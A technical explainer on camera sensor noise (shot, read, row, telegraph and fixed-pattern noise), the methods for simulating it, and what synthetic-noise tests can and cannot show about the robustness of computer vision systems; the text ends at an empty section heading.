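# Can simulated camera noise support claims that a vision system is robust?

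## How camera noise arises and what a robustness claim says

Camera noise is variation in an image's pixel values that comes from the randomness of light and the camera's electronics rather than from the scene. It matters in computer vision, which uses software to classify pictures, find pedestrians or guide robots, because a system that works on clean images may fail on grainy ones. Developers usually test for this in the easiest way, by using a computer to add random errors to the pixels of existing images and measuring how far accuracy falls. A synthetic corruption is a degradation that a computer applies to an existing image, while a real capture is an image that was degraded inside a physical camera. When accuracy holds up under synthetic corruption, developers tend to call the system robust.

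Whether the test supports that word depends on how closely the added errors resemble a camera's, and on what the developer means by it.

### From light to raw image

A camera sensor is a grid of pixels. *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (Wei, Fu and colleagues, 2021) describes how a CMOS sensor, the dominant type today, turns light into numbers. Each pixel converts incoming photons into electrons, which are then converted into a voltage. An amplifier raises the voltage by a factor that the photographer sets through the ISO value, and a converter turns the result into a digital number. The resulting grid of numbers is the raw image, the sensor's output before the camera processes it into a viewable picture. Every stage adds its own errors.

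The first kind of camera noise is shot noise, which arises because photons arrive at random moments. Even under steady light, a pixel counts a different number in each exposure. The counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so a pixel that collects 100 electrons on average varies by about 10 between exposures, and one that collects 10,000 varies by about 100. Better sensors cannot remove this variation, because it is a property of light. At high counts the Poisson distribution looks much like a Gaussian, or bell curve. In *High-level numerical simulations of noise in CCD and CMOS photosensors*, Konnik and Welsh (2014) accept that approximation above roughly 1,000 photons and reject it for low light.

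Heat frees electrons too, and the pixel counts them as if light had produced them. This dark current adds more electrons the longer the exposure lasts, and by Konnik and Welsh's figures it doubles with every 6 to 8 °C of warming. A sensor that runs 30 °C warmer therefore collects about 13 to 32 times as many of these electrons. They may still be negligible in short exposures. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2025) neglect them for exposures of up to hundreds of milliseconds in *Towards Spatially-Varying Gain and Binning*.

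Read noise is the error that the sensor's electronics add when they read out a pixel, whatever the pixel's brightness. Some engineers also count the random part of dark current as read noise. Circuits that serve a whole row of pixels add row noise, which shifts every pixel in the row by the same amount and leaves faint horizontal stripes in the image. Columns can also produce stripes, because the pixels in a column share an amplifier, but Wei and colleagues found this column noise negligible in the cameras they measured.

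Other errors form a fixed pattern that repeats in every frame, so averaging frames cannot remove it, though calibration can remove much of it. Pixels differ slightly in how strongly they respond to the same light, typically by 1 or 2 per cent according to Konnik and Welsh. This difference grows in proportion to the signal, while shot noise grows only with the signal's square root, so at 10,000 electrons a 1 per cent difference is as large as the shot noise. Hot pixels have an abnormally high dark current and show up as bright dots.

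Random telegraph noise makes a pixel's output jump between a few discrete levels. A defect in the pixel's transistor traps a charge and later releases it, and each capture or release shifts the output by a fixed step at an unpredictable time. *Characterization of Low Light Performance of a CMOS sensor* (2021) reports a pixel that jumped among three levels. *Scientific CMOS sensors in Astronomy* (2023) reports one that was at its upper level in 10.6 per cent of readings and at its lower level in 3 per cent, so even its average over many frames was wrong.

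Few pixels are this noisy, but a large sensor can still have thousands of them. On the detector in *Introducing the Condor Array Telescope* (2023), the median pixel had a noise of 1.2 electrons, while 2 per cent of pixels exceeded 5 electrons and 0.3 per cent exceeded 10. On a ten-megapixel sensor, 0.3 per cent would be 30,000 pixels. The telescope's builders saw no natural dividing line between ordinary read noise and telegraph noise, because the distribution of noise across pixels has a single peak. *Optimal mitigation of random telegraph noise for improved photometry* (2026) treats pixels with telegraph noise as a separate case, with parameters that differ from pixel to pixel. Either way, a noise model that uses the same Gaussian for every pixel leaves these pixels out. They are one reason real sensor noise can have a heavy tail, meaning far more extreme values than a Gaussian of the same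 variance would produce.

Some cameras correct these pixels before the user sees the image. *High-Precision Photometry with a scientific CMOS Camera* (Apergis et al., 2025) describes a camera that compares pixels with their neighbours in real time and replaces outliers with the neighbours' average. Images from such a camera may therefore lack part of the sensor's noise.

Quantisation, the rounding of the voltage to a whole number, adds the last error. The error's standard deviation is about 0.29 of one step. *Noise, signal-to-noise ratio and dynamic range*, an MIT textbook chapter, explains that this error seldom limits quality as long as the step is smaller than the rest of the noise.

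### Why dim light makes images noisy

How much these errors matter depends on how much light the pixel collected. For a pixel that collects S electrons on average and has a read noise of r electrons, the signal-to-noise ratio is

S / √(S + r²)

Shot noise and read noise are independent, so their variances, S and r², add, and the standard deviation of the total noise is √(S + r²). With a read noise of 3 electrons, a pixel with a signal of 400 electrons has a signal-to-noise ratio of 400/√409, or about 19.8, and a pixel with a signal of 16 electrons has a ratio of 16/√25, or 3.2. The brighter pixel has the larger typical error, about 20 electrons against 5, but this is 5 per cent of its signal, compared with 31 per cent for the darker pixel.

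Read noise greatly lowers the dim pixel's signal-to-noise ratio but hardly affects the bright pixel's. *Exposure-Referred Signal-to-Noise Ratio for Digital Image Sensors* (Gnanasambandam and Chan, 2021) gives a range of 2 to tens of electrons for read noise in conventional CMOS sensors. With read noise of 10 electrons instead of 3, the ratio becomes 17.9 for the bright pixel and 1.5 for the dim one. Wei and colleagues associate an ordinary photograph with about 1,000 photons per pixel, moonlight with about 10 and starlight with about 1, so the 16-electron pixel is not far from moonlight.

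Gnanasambandam and Chan point out that the formula is a simplification. It leaves out dark current, differences between pixels, defects and quantisation, and it assumes that a pixel can hold any number of electrons. Once a real pixel is full, its readings stop varying. A ratio computed from the output alone would then rise sharply, even though the pixel had stopped recording anything about the scene.

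Most of the grain in photographs taken at high ISO settings comes from the shortage of light that led someone to raise the setting. The amplifier multiplies the signal and its shot noise by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. Read noise arises partly before the amplifier and partly after it. Martinec (2008), in *Noise, Dynamic Range and Bit Depth in Digital SLRs*, fitted measured read noise with the formula R² = (G·R₀)² + R₁², where G is the gain, R₀ the noise from before the amplifier and R₁ the noise from after it. *Photographic Noise Performance Measures Based on RAW Files Analysis of Consumer Cameras* warns that the total R grows with the ISO setting, but it grows by a smaller factor than the signal, because the signal is multiplied by G while R₁ stays fixed.

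Yang and colleagues therefore divide everything by the gain, and the signal-to-noise ratio becomes

S / √(S + σ_pre² + σ_post²/g²)

where σ_pre and σ_post are the read noise before and after the amplifier and g is the gain. On most sensors, they write, σ_post is ten to a hundred times σ_pre. Suppose the two are 10 electrons and 1 electron. A pixel with 16 electrons then has a ratio of 1.5 at a gain of 1 and of 3.8 at a gain of 10, so a higher setting at the same exposure gives a cleaner dark region. The price is that bright regions saturate sooner.

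Photographers and automatic cameras often raise the ISO value to shorten the exposure. With four times the gain and a quarter of the light, the picture looks as bright as before, but a pixel that had 400 electrons now has 100, and its signal-to-noise ratio (with a read noise of 3 electrons) drops from 19.8 to 9.6. A test report that gives only an ISO value doesn't show how much light the sensor received, which mattered most.

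### What processing does to the noise

Most vision systems receive images that an image signal processor (ISP) has produced from raw data by demosaicing, denoising, tone mapping and compression. On phones the ISP is a dedicated chip, and *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017) describes it stage by stage. These stages are meant to make pictures look good and files small, but they also change the noise substantially.

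Demosaicing has the clearest effect. Each pixel sits behind a red, green or blue filter and measures only that colour, so the ISP fills in the two missing colours from neighbouring pixels. This spreads an error in one pixel to the pixels around it. Guo, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *How to Best Combine Demosaicing and Denoising?*, measured this effect by adding independent Gaussian noise to unprocessed mosaics, running several demosaicing algorithms and comparing the remaining errors of adjacent pixels. In the red channel, the correlation between horizontal neighbours rose from practically zero to 0.42 with an older interpolation method and to 0.13 with a neural network. However, the neural network produced a stronger correlation between red and green errors, 0.90 against 0.48 for the older method. The look of noise in a finished picture therefore depends on which demosaicing algorithm the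 camera maker chose.

Correlation matters because vision software combines neighbouring pixels. Averaging two pixels with independent errors cuts the noise to 71 per cent of its former size, but if their errors have a correlation of 0.42, averaging cuts it only to 84 per cent. Guo and colleagues found a related effect with a standard denoising program. Demosaicing had slightly reduced the errors, from 20 units to between 17 and 18, yet the program worked best when set for noise of 30. The program was designed for independent errors, and errors that spread over several pixels are harder to tell apart from detail in the scene. A detector or classifier may react differently from a denoiser, but the result shows that two images with equally large errors need not be equally hard to process.

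In *Non-Semantic Evaluation of Image Forensics Tools*, Bammey, Nikoukhah and colleagues (2021) tracked the noise of one Canon camera through the later processing stages. In the raw image, the noise variance rises linearly with brightness. White balance multiplies each colour channel by its own constant, so it raises the noise by a different amount in each. Gamma correction, a curve that brightens dark tones, increases the noise further, and the noise no longer simply rises with brightness. JPEG compression then reduces the noise, mostly by discarding small, fine-grained variations.

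A curve also changes the shape of the noise distribution. Take a dark pixel with a true value of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and errors of 0.01 in either direction. A typical gamma curve (the power 1/2.2) maps the true value to 0.169, the high reading to 0.203 and the low one to 0.123. The errors are now 0.034 upwards and 0.046 downwards, so their average is no longer zero. Clipping also distorts the shape, because the camera cannot record a negative value. In the MIT chapter, a nearly black pixel read exactly 0 in about 44 per cent of frames. The resulting noise is neither Gaussian nor Poisson. The Poisson rule ties the variance to a count of photons, and processed values have lost their direct relation to that count, as *Combining Pre- and Post-Demosaicking Noise Removal for RAW Video* (2024) notes. Sharpening adds errors that the sensor never made, according to *Modeling sRGB Camera Noise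 with Normalizing Flows* (2022). An ISP also adjusts some regions more than others, which makes the noise depend on what the picture shows, an effect that *NM-FlowGAN* (2023) tries to model.

For these reasons Wei and colleagues model noise in the raw image, before the ISP processes it. *A Generative Model for Digital Camera Noise Synthesis* (2023) supports this choice by reporting that drawing each pixel's error independently was enough to imitate raw noise but inadequate for finished pictures. Row noise is an exception to that independence, and it is visible in very dark images. Many robustness tests still add independent Gaussian errors to finished pictures, which imitates neither the sensor nor the ISP.

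A simulation can get the amount of noise wrong as well as its structure. Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022), in *Camera simulation for robot simulation*, looked at pictures from a USB camera on a small self-driving vehicle in an indoor laboratory. After processing and downsizing, the remaining noise was less than half of the smallest step that the image format can record, and they left noise out of their baseline simulation. Noise would matter more for a camera in the dark.

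### Noise and other kinds of shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use. If test images follow a distribution P_test and images in use follow P_use, an error rate measured under P_test may not hold under P_use. One such shift is more noise in use than in testing. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) distinguish shifts in composition (what is in the frame and how it is arranged), environment (chiefly the light), and the camera sensor and its settings.

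A finer division helps in judging noise tests. Noise scatters a pixel's readings around an expected value. Exposure changes that expected value, and overexposure wipes out detail in highlights while underexposure wipes it out in shadows. The optics can blur, defocus or distort the image before it reaches the sensor. Fog and rain scatter light on its way to the lens, which lowers contrast and hides objects. Scene content can also change while the imaging stays perfect, as when a pedestrian carries a ladder or a street has a kind of vehicle that the training images lacked.

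Outside the laboratory, these changes rarely occur one at a time. Baek and colleagues write that a higher ISO value brightens the image and may make it noisier, a slower shutter adds motion blur, and a wider aperture leaves less of the scene in focus. Driving at night brings noise, underexposure, blur and glare together, with different road users in view, whereas a test that adds noise to daytime pictures changes only the noise.

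Noise may not be the most important part of a simulation. Elmquist and colleagues switched parts of a simulated camera and scene on and off, and compared how vision software responded to the simulated and the real images. Large-scale changes in colour, scene and location affected the software far more than small local artefacts did. The noise they added was mild, about two and a half levels of an 8-bit image, so the result is weak evidence about very dark scenes. It is still evidence against using noise to represent difficult conditions in general.

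### Ranking, conditional and deployment claims

"Our system is robust to camera noise" can mean several things, and they call for different evidence.

In a ranking claim, a developer says that one model withstands real conditions better than another, for example that detector B copes with low-light camera noise better than detector A. The direct evidence is a comparison of both detectors on the same real captures, with a gap too large to be chance. Synthetic noise can serve instead if someone has shown, over many models, that the order on synthetic images matches the order on real ones. The simulation can be too harsh or too gentle, and so give the wrong error rates, but still put the models in the right order, provided it does not favour one of them. It could favour detector B if the developers had trained B on the same noise they test with.

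A conditional claim gives an error or failure rate under a stated noise model, meaning a probability distribution from which a computer draws the simulated noise. For example, "With Poisson shot noise at an average of 16 electrons per pixel and Gaussian read noise of 3 electrons, added to the raw image, the detector misses 4 per cent of the pedestrians in our test set." Simulation is the right way to test such a claim, which can be true even if no existing camera fits the description. The claim must fully specify the noise model, the images and the stage at which noise is added, and it must rest on enough trials. If the pedestrians are a random sample of 1,000, a measured 4 per cent has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points either way. Drawing fresh noise a thousand times over the same fifty pedestrians would not give the same assurance about other pedestrians. In some cases a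 certificate, which is a proved or statistically guaranteed bound on errors, can replace the measured rate.

A deployment claim gives an error or failure rate under the conditions a system will meet in use, such as "On our customers' vehicles at night, the detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in a thousand." Supporting this claim requires real captures from the cameras in question, in the mix of conditions those vehicles encounter, or a measured link between simulated results and real ones. Even if the detector missed nobody in the test, it would take about 3,000 independent encounters with pedestrians to support "fewer than one in a thousand" with 95 per cent confidence.

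The step from a conditional claim to a deployment claim is where most of the trouble lies. The failure rate in use is an average over conditions c, weighted by how often each one occurs:

P(failure) = Σ P(c) × P(failure | c)

A noise test estimates, at best, one of the terms P(failure | c). It does not measure how often condition c occurs. Suppose a detector fails on 1 per cent of ordinary images and 10 per cent of very noisy ones. If 5 per cent of the images in use are very noisy, it fails on 1.45 per cent overall, and if 30 per cent are, it fails on 3.7 per cent. The same test result is compatible with both overall rates, and neither rate includes failures caused by fog, a dirty lens or the pedestrian with the ladder.

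## How sensor noise is simulated, from Gaussian noise to heavy tails

The simplest noise model has one parameter and needs no camera data. More detailed methods imitate the sensor stage by stage, reuse noise from real frames, or train a neural network to generate noise. A conditional claim holds only for the noise used in the test, so its scope depends on what the noise model includes.

### Gaussian noise and the Poisson-Gaussian model

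Additive Gaussian noise gives every pixel an independent error with the same spread:

y = x + n, with n ~ N(0, σ²)

Here x is the clean pixel value, y is the noisy one, and σ is the standard deviation of the error, which the developer picks by hand. Because σ is the same for every pixel, the model cannot reproduce shot noise, which grows with brightness. For example, a pixel with a signal of 400 electrons and a read noise of 3 electrons should have a σ of 20.2 electrons. If the developer uses that value everywhere, a pixel with a signal of 16 electrons also gets a typical error of about 20 electrons, when on a real sensor it would be 5. If the developer sets σ to 5 instead, the bright pixel gets only about a quarter of the noise it should have.

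The Poisson-Gaussian model fixes this by drawing a photon count first and adding read noise afterwards:

y = K·P + n, with P ~ Poisson(x/K) and n ~ N(0, b)

K is the gain, in digital levels per electron, so x/K is the expected number of electrons. The count P has a variance of x/K. Multiplying the count by K multiplies its variance by K², which gives Kx, and read noise adds b. With a written for the gain, the total is

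Var(y) = a·x + b

With a gain of 2 levels per electron and a read noise of 3 electrons, or 6 levels, a is 2 and b is 36. The 16-electron pixel has a clean value of 32 levels, so its variance is 2 × 32 + 36 = 100. Its standard deviation is therefore 10 levels, which is the correct 5 electrons.

Many developers replace the Poisson count with a Gaussian of the same variance. Dong, Maggioni and colleagues (2021), in *Residual Contrastive Learning for Image Reconstruction*, drew noise from N(0, λ_shot·x + λ_read) and varied the two λ values between images to imitate different cameras and settings. *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025) uses the same approximation for dark scenes, where it is least accurate. When a real pixel averages 1 electron per exposure, its count is zero in 37 per cent of exposures and never negative, but the Gaussian gives a negative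 count 16 per cent of the time.

With or without the shortcut, the errors are independent from pixel to pixel and average zero, and the read noise is Gaussian. Dong and colleagues also assume that the noise distribution does not depend on a pixel's position. For some cameras, these assumptions reduce accuracy very little. *SNIC* (2025) calibrated the Poisson-Gaussian model separately for each colour channel and ISO value, and found it so accurate on Sony sensors that adding noise from real dark recordings brought no measurable improvement.

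### Modelling the electronics

In very dark images the remaining errors become visible. Wei, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising*, therefore gave the electronics more terms:

y = x + K·N_p + N_read + N_row + N_q

The table lists these terms, along with a colour offset that Wei and colleagues added in their 2021 extension.

| Term | Distribution | One draw for each |
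|---|---|---|
| Shot noise, N_p | Poisson count minus its mean | pixel |
| Read noise, N_read | Tukey lambda, with a shape and a scale parameter | pixel |
| Row noise, N_row | Gaussian, N(0, σ_r²) | row |
| Quantisation, N_q | uniform between −q/2 and q/2, where q is one digital step | pixel |
| Colour offset, μ_c (2021) | sampled from measured offsets | colour channel |

Wei and colleagues include dark current in read noise instead of giving it a separate term. They also treat all pixels as equally sensitive to light and leave out column noise.

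The parameters cannot be chosen independently, because read noise and row noise (in digital levels) both rise with the gain, K. Wei and colleagues draw the logarithm of K uniformly over the camera's range, then draw the logarithms of the two noise scales from Gaussians centred on lines fitted to calibration data. To make a dark image, they divide a clean raw image by a factor between 100 and 300, add the noise, and multiply the result by the same factor, which amplifies the noise along with the scene.

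In *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind*, Mohammadi, Honari and colleagues (2026) deliberately broke the link between gain and noise by drawing each parameter separately from a broad range. They did this to train a denoiser for cameras they had never measured. This sampling exposes a network to more variety, but some of the combinations may match no real camera. An error rate averaged over such a mixture is valid for that mixture but hard to translate into a claim about one product.

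The colour offset exists because noise in the dark doesn't quite average zero. A camera subtracts a black level, the expected reading from a pixel that receives no light, but the true level can differ slightly between colour channels. If one channel of a 14-bit raw image is 2 levels too high, 100-fold brightening raises the error to 1.2 per cent of the full range, and a typical gamma curve raises it to 13 per cent, or about 34 on the usual 0 to 255 scale. Black areas then take on a visible tint. Mohammadi and colleagues blame a mismatch between the true black level and the one in the image's metadata, which changes with temperature and exposure time. They simulate the offset by shifting the whole image by a single value drawn from a uniform distribution.

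Adding the offset to the training noise removed much, but not all, of the tint from the denoised pictures. A separate network that estimates the offset before denoising helped with the rest, so the leftover tint may have come from the denoiser rather than the noise model.

Wei and colleagues measured the contribution of each noise term by training the same denoising network on increasingly detailed simulated noise and testing it on real photographs from a Sony camera. They scored the output by peak signal-to-noise ratio, where a gain of 3 decibels means half the mean squared error. On indoor images that needed 250-fold brightening, replacing the Gaussian approximation with the true Poisson distribution added 1.5 decibels, and using the Tukey lambda distribution added another 2.1. Row noise added 0.4 and quantisation 0.2. In their 2021 tests, on a larger set that included outdoor scenes, the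 Tukey lambda distribution added only 0.9 decibels, while the colour offset added 2.2. The heavy tail was therefore worth modelling, but the colour offset, a small constant error, mattered more. The relative importance of the terms could well be different for a detector.

### How the Tukey lambda distribution sets the tail

Statisticians define the Tukey lambda distribution by its quantile function, which converts a probability into a value. To produce one error, a computer draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and calculates

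Q(u) = (u^L − (1 − u)^L) / L

It then multiplies Q(u) by the scale parameter and adds any offset. Values of u near 0.5 give small errors, and values near 0 or 1 give extreme ones. The shape parameter L (the lambda in the name) controls how extreme they are.

At L = 0.14 the distribution closely resembles a Gaussian. As L approaches 0, the formula becomes ln(u/(1 − u)), which gives the logistic distribution, whose tails fall off exponentially. Below 0 the tails follow a power law, and the probability of exceeding a large value q is about (1 + |L|·q)^(−1/|L|). Far out in the tail, doubling q divides this probability by about 2¹⁰, or 1,000, when L = −0.1, but by only about 2⁴, or 16, when L = −0.25. When L is −0.5 or lower, the variance is infinite.

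Any positive L puts a hard limit on the errors, because Q(u) cannot go beyond ±1/L. At L = 0.14 the limit is 4.9 standard deviations, so the "Gaussian" member of the family produces fewer extremes than a real Gaussian. Wei and colleagues describe every L below 0.14 as heavy-tailed. When L is between 0 and 0.14, moderately large errors are more common than under a Gaussian, but errors beyond the limit are still impossible.

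Wei and colleagues attribute the tail to flicker noise (a slow drift in the transistor's output) and spikes of dark current, as well as random telegraph noise. They found that the best value of L differed for each camera and that the fit was better than with a Gaussian. They rejected an older proposal that produces the tail from a mixture of two Poisson distributions, because the tail appears in frames taken without light.

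To show how much L matters, the table gives the expected number of extreme pixels in one 12-megapixel frame when all the distributions have the same variance.

| Distribution | Beyond 6 standard deviations | Beyond 12 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Tukey lambda, L = 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Gaussian | 0.02 | practically 0 |
| Logistic (L = 0) | 450 | 0.008 |
| Tukey lambda, L = −0.1 | 5,500 | 60 |

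A camera would produce one six-sigma pixel in about 40 frames with Gaussian noise, but 450 in every frame with logistic noise of equal variance. The two would be indistinguishable in a test report that states only the variance. Lowering L from 0 (logistic noise) to −0.1 multiplies the count by a further 12, so if extreme pixels cause a system's failures, a small error in L causes a large error in the simulated failure rate. The power law is also an extrapolation beyond the engineers' recorded readings, and a real sensor cannot output a value above its maximum.

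### When extreme pixels matter

An outlier in the read noise is equally large in bright and dark regions, but it is easier to see in dark ones. If the read noise has a standard deviation of 3 electrons, a six-standard-deviation outlier is 18 electrons. That is less than the shot noise of a pixel that collects 400 electrons, which has a standard deviation of 20, but it shows up as a bright dot against a background of 1 electron.

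Shrinking an image can hide outliers in the ordinary noise, and many networks take images far smaller than 12 megapixels. If software averages blocks of 6 × 6 pixels, a six-sigma outlier shifts its block's average by one sixth of a standard deviation, which is as large as the ordinary noise in that average. Software that keeps only one pixel out of every 36 would pass on about 12 of the 450 outliers at full strength. Outliers should matter most to networks that read raw data or full-resolution crops, and to networks that detect objects a few pixels wide, such as distant lights.

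The ISP may also remove the outliers first, with a correction stage like the one in Apergis and colleagues' camera. If an outlier is still there at demosaicing, it becomes a small coloured blotch that no longer looks like a single bad pixel. Denoising is not a dependable substitute for the correction stage, because Wei and colleagues found that BM3D, a standard denoising program without a neural network, left the extreme values in their dark images.

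A developer who simulates a heavy tail but skips the correction stage therefore tests the network on dots that the camera would have removed. Someone who uses Gaussian noise for a camera without such a stage leaves out dots that the network would see in use. Which mistake is worse depends on the network and the light level. Measuring how many dots get through requires frames from the actual camera, before and after its ISP.

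### Stripes, fixed defects and time

When a simulation draws each pixel's error separately, averaging over many pixels removes almost all of the noise. Real sensors also have row noise, an error shared by every pixel in a row, which averaging along the row doesn't reduce. If read noise is 3 electrons and row noise is 0.3, row noise makes up about 1 per cent of their combined variance in a single pixel. Averaging 100 pixels along the row cuts the read noise to 0.3 electrons but leaves the row noise at 0.3, so row noise then makes up half the variance. A network that combines many pixels to find a faint horizontal edge could therefore react to noise that looks negligible in per-pixel statistics.

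Neighbouring pixels can also affect each other. *LiteKD-Net* (Zhou, 2026) imitates this crosstalk in small phone sensors by blurring the image slightly after adding shot, read and row noise. Each pixel keeps a share of 1 − 5c of its own value, and takes c from each of the four nearest neighbours and c/4 from each diagonal one. With c = 0.05, the blur gives previously independent errors in adjacent pixels a correlation of about 0.14 and reduces the noise by a quarter. This correlation is realistic for electrical coupling between readings, but not for photons or electrons that stray before readout, because each still ends up in one pixel and the counts stay independent.

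Defects that stay in place need a different model. Zeng (2025), in *PGRF*, objects that most physics-based simulations use one distribution for the whole sensor, although manufacturing leaves each pixel slightly different. His model contains the term

N_dark·(1 + N_FP)

where N_dark is the noise from dark current and N_FP a fixed value for each pixel, so a pixel's own defect scales its dark noise. He estimates the noise pixel by pixel from calibration frames. *Denoising the Deep Sky* (2026) does something similar for the CCD sensors of telescopes. Its read noise is the sum of a fixed map of the sensor, a random offset for each row and a random error for each pixel.

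Even if every pixel's noise is Gaussian, the combined readings can have a heavy tail because some pixels are noisier than others. For example, a sensor loosely based on the Condor telescope's detector might have Gaussian read noise of 1.2 electrons in 99.7 per cent of its pixels and 10 electrons in the other 0.3 per cent. The combined readings have a standard deviation of 1.3 electrons, and in a 12-megapixel frame about 15,000 readings lie beyond six standard deviations. A Tukey lambda distribution could imitate the combined histogram, but it would scatter the outliers over new positions in each frame, whereas on this sensor nearly all of them come from the same 36,000 pixels.

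Wei and colleagues simulate a video clip by choosing the noise parameters once and drawing fresh noise for every frame. Averaging 16 frames of such a clip cuts the noise to a quarter, but averaging would not reduce a fixed defect. Telegraph noise falls in between because a pixel may hold one level for several frames before it jumps.

Noise that persists across frames also changes failure rates. Suppose that noise causes a false detection in 1 per cent of frames, and that a tracker reports only objects it detects in three consecutive frames. If the noise is independent in each frame, false detections occur in all three frames in about one in a million three-frame sequences. But if a cluster of fixed defects causes the false detection, it can recur in all three frames, and the tracker then reports an object that isn't there. A developer who tests the tracker with fresh noise in each frame would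 greatly underestimate how often this happens.

### Recorded dark frames

A developer can avoid most of these modelling choices by photographing the noise. With the lens covered, a camera records a dark frame, which contains everything that doesn't depend on light, including stripes, defects, offsets and the tail. The simulation then needs only shot noise in addition:

y = K·P + d_j, with P ~ Poisson(x/K)

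where d_j is a randomly chosen dark frame after subtraction of the black level. *SNIC* uses this method for cameras that benefit from it. It picks one of ten dark frames and keeps it aligned with the image, so that each defect lands on the pixel that has it. A random shift would move the defects and could put a red pixel's noise on a green one.

*Practical Noise Modeling for SPAD Intensity Imaging* (2026) compared several ways to simulate noise in sensors that register individual photons. Reusing recorded dark frames gave the closest match to a real dark frame, which the paper attributes to the noise coming from real dark frames. A good match on dark frames is therefore almost guaranteed, and it provides little evidence that the method is accurate for lit scenes, where shot noise still comes from a formula.

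A test with 1,000 images would also use each of the ten frames about 100 times, repeating the same random errors in the same places. The ten frames would probably not include anything that happens in only one frame out of a thousand, such as a burst of interference. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that the recordings hold only for one camera, ISO value, exposure time and temperature. Frames recorded in a cool laboratory would understate the noise of a camera behind a windscreen in summer.

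### Learned generators

Neural networks can learn to produce noise from examples. In a normalizing flow, the network is a chain of invertible functions g that turns Gaussian random numbers z into a noise pattern n. Invertibility makes it possible to calculate how probable the network considers any real noise pattern:

log p(n) = log p_z(g⁻¹(n)) + log |det ∂g⁻¹/∂n|

Training adjusts the functions to make the recorded noise as probable as possible. Noise Flow, which Abdelhamed and colleagues introduced in 2019, combines this approach with physics. According to Zeng, one of its layers makes the noise depend on brightness and another represents the ISO setting.

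A generative adversarial network instead trains two networks against each other, one to produce noise and the other to distinguish it from real noise. Zeng describes two hybrids. Monakhova and colleagues used adversarial training to set the parameters of a physical noise model. Zhang and colleagues gave the second network the noise's Fourier transform, in which regular stripes stand out.

Diffusion models turn random numbers into a realistic pattern over many small steps. *Dark Noise Diffusion* (2025) reproduced a smooth brightening at the bottom of a real noise image, which a model that generates each pixel's noise independently cannot do. It also separates noise that depends on light from noise that doesn't. The paper reports that the generator does poorly on camera settings absent from its training data, and suggests adding a physical model. *Parametric Gaussian Noise Mixer (PGNM)* (2026)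 cites two generators for finished pictures that Ko and colleagues published in 2026. One is a diffusion model that represents the noise through learned prompts. The other, YeTI, needs only two noisy images, according to its title.

Most noise generators learn from pairs of noisy and clean images, using the difference as the noise, so they also learn any errors in the clean image. Mohammadi and colleagues found distorted colours in the supposedly clean images of SIDD, a smartphone photo dataset often used for this training. Wei and colleagues compared their own physical noise model with Noise Flow, a generator from 2019. On real images that needed 250-fold brightening, a denoiser trained on Noise Flow's output scored 37.0 decibels, against 40.6 for one trained on the physical model. Because they tested their own model against an older one, the result is weak evidence about current generators.

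Rare events are harder for generators to reproduce, because a network trained on a hundred million pixels has almost no information about errors that occur once in a billion. A generator's design can also rule out a heavy tail. If it starts from Gaussian numbers and never stretches the differences between them by more than a fixed factor, its output has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, apart from scale. So realistic-looking noise is weak support for a claim about failures that depend on extreme values. Such a generator also has no single parameter, as the Tukey lambda model does, that a developer could vary to see how much the tail matters.

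### Adding noise to the raw image or the finished picture

The physical models all describe raw images, but most picture collections contain only finished pictures. Developers often add noise directly to these, as in ImageNet-C, a widely used robustness benchmark. *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* criticises earlier low-light simulations for adding noise this way. If developers instead add noise to the raw image and then run the camera's own ISP, the finished picture automatically includes the ISP's changes to the noise.

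The cleanest simulations start from real raw images. *Making the Discrete Continuous* (2026) tests how well software detects people as the light fades. It converts each raw image from digital levels to electrons, lowers the light level in software, and converts the result back. This gives the same scene at many intermediate light levels, which would be difficult to photograph.

Dividing pixel values to simulate lower light shrinks the shot noise already in the image too much. Dividing a pixel of 1,600 electrons by 100 gives 16 electrons but reduces its error from 40 to 0.4, whereas a real pixel with 16 electrons has an error of 4. Adding fresh Poisson noise to the divided image nearly corrects this, with only 1 per cent too much variance. If the light is merely halved, the same method gives 50 per cent too much variance, because more of the original noise remains. An exact method is to keep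 each electron with a probability equal to the desired fraction of light, because a Poisson count thinned in this way is still a Poisson count.

Some raw simulations add no noise. *RAWild* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a physics-based pipeline that varies exposure, colour response, black level, saturation and bit depth to imitate many sensors, but adds neither shot noise nor read noise. When it darkens an image eightfold, the signal and existing noise shrink together, whereas in a real exposure with an eighth of the light, the signal-to-noise ratio would fall by a factor of at least 2.8. The pipeline serves its purpose of training detectors for different sensors, but good results on its images would not show robustness to noise.

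A developer who has no raw images can "unprocess" finished pictures by running an ISP backwards. This means undoing the tone and gamma curves, converting the colours back to the camera's own, dividing out the white balance and discarding two of the three colour values at each pixel. The developer then adds sensor noise and runs the steps forwards again. Liu and colleagues trace the idea to Brooks and colleagues (2019), who inverted each step with a formula. CycleISP (2020) and Invertible ISP (2021) learn the inversion with neural networks, and ReRAW (2025) reconstructs the raw images of a specific sensor to train detectors.

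Unprocessing cannot restore detail lost in the ISP, such as clipped highlights, and a denoiser has already altered the original noise. Rounding to 8 bits also leaves gaps between raw values. With a gamma of 2.2, the two brightest levels of a finished picture lie about 140 levels apart in a 14-bit raw image. The gaps are smaller in dark pictures made from bright ones, because dividing the raw values by 100 also divides the gaps. The accuracy of the inversion also depends on how well the developer knows the ISP, and camera makers rarely publish its details.

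As a shortcut, Zhou undoes only the gamma curve, adds noise and restores the curve. He acknowledges that this leaves out demosaicing, white balance, colour correction and tone mapping. The noise grows with brightness roughly as it should, but lacks the patterns that demosaicing creates.

Even a partial ISP can be good enough for some purposes. Wei and colleagues passed simulated raw noise through white balance, colour correction and a response curve measured on a Sony camera, without demosaicing. A denoiser trained on the result scored within 0.2 to 0.6 decibels of one trained on real pairs. But the training noise and the test images went through the same simple ISP, so the experiment did not test how well it approximates a phone's. Wei and colleagues state that their method can't handle footage from surveillance cameras or pictures from the internet, for which no raw images are available.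 A developer who buys a camera with a closed ISP has much the same problem, because they can simulate the sensor's noise in detail but don't know what will remain of it in the pictures the network receives.

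## How simulated noise is checked against real captures

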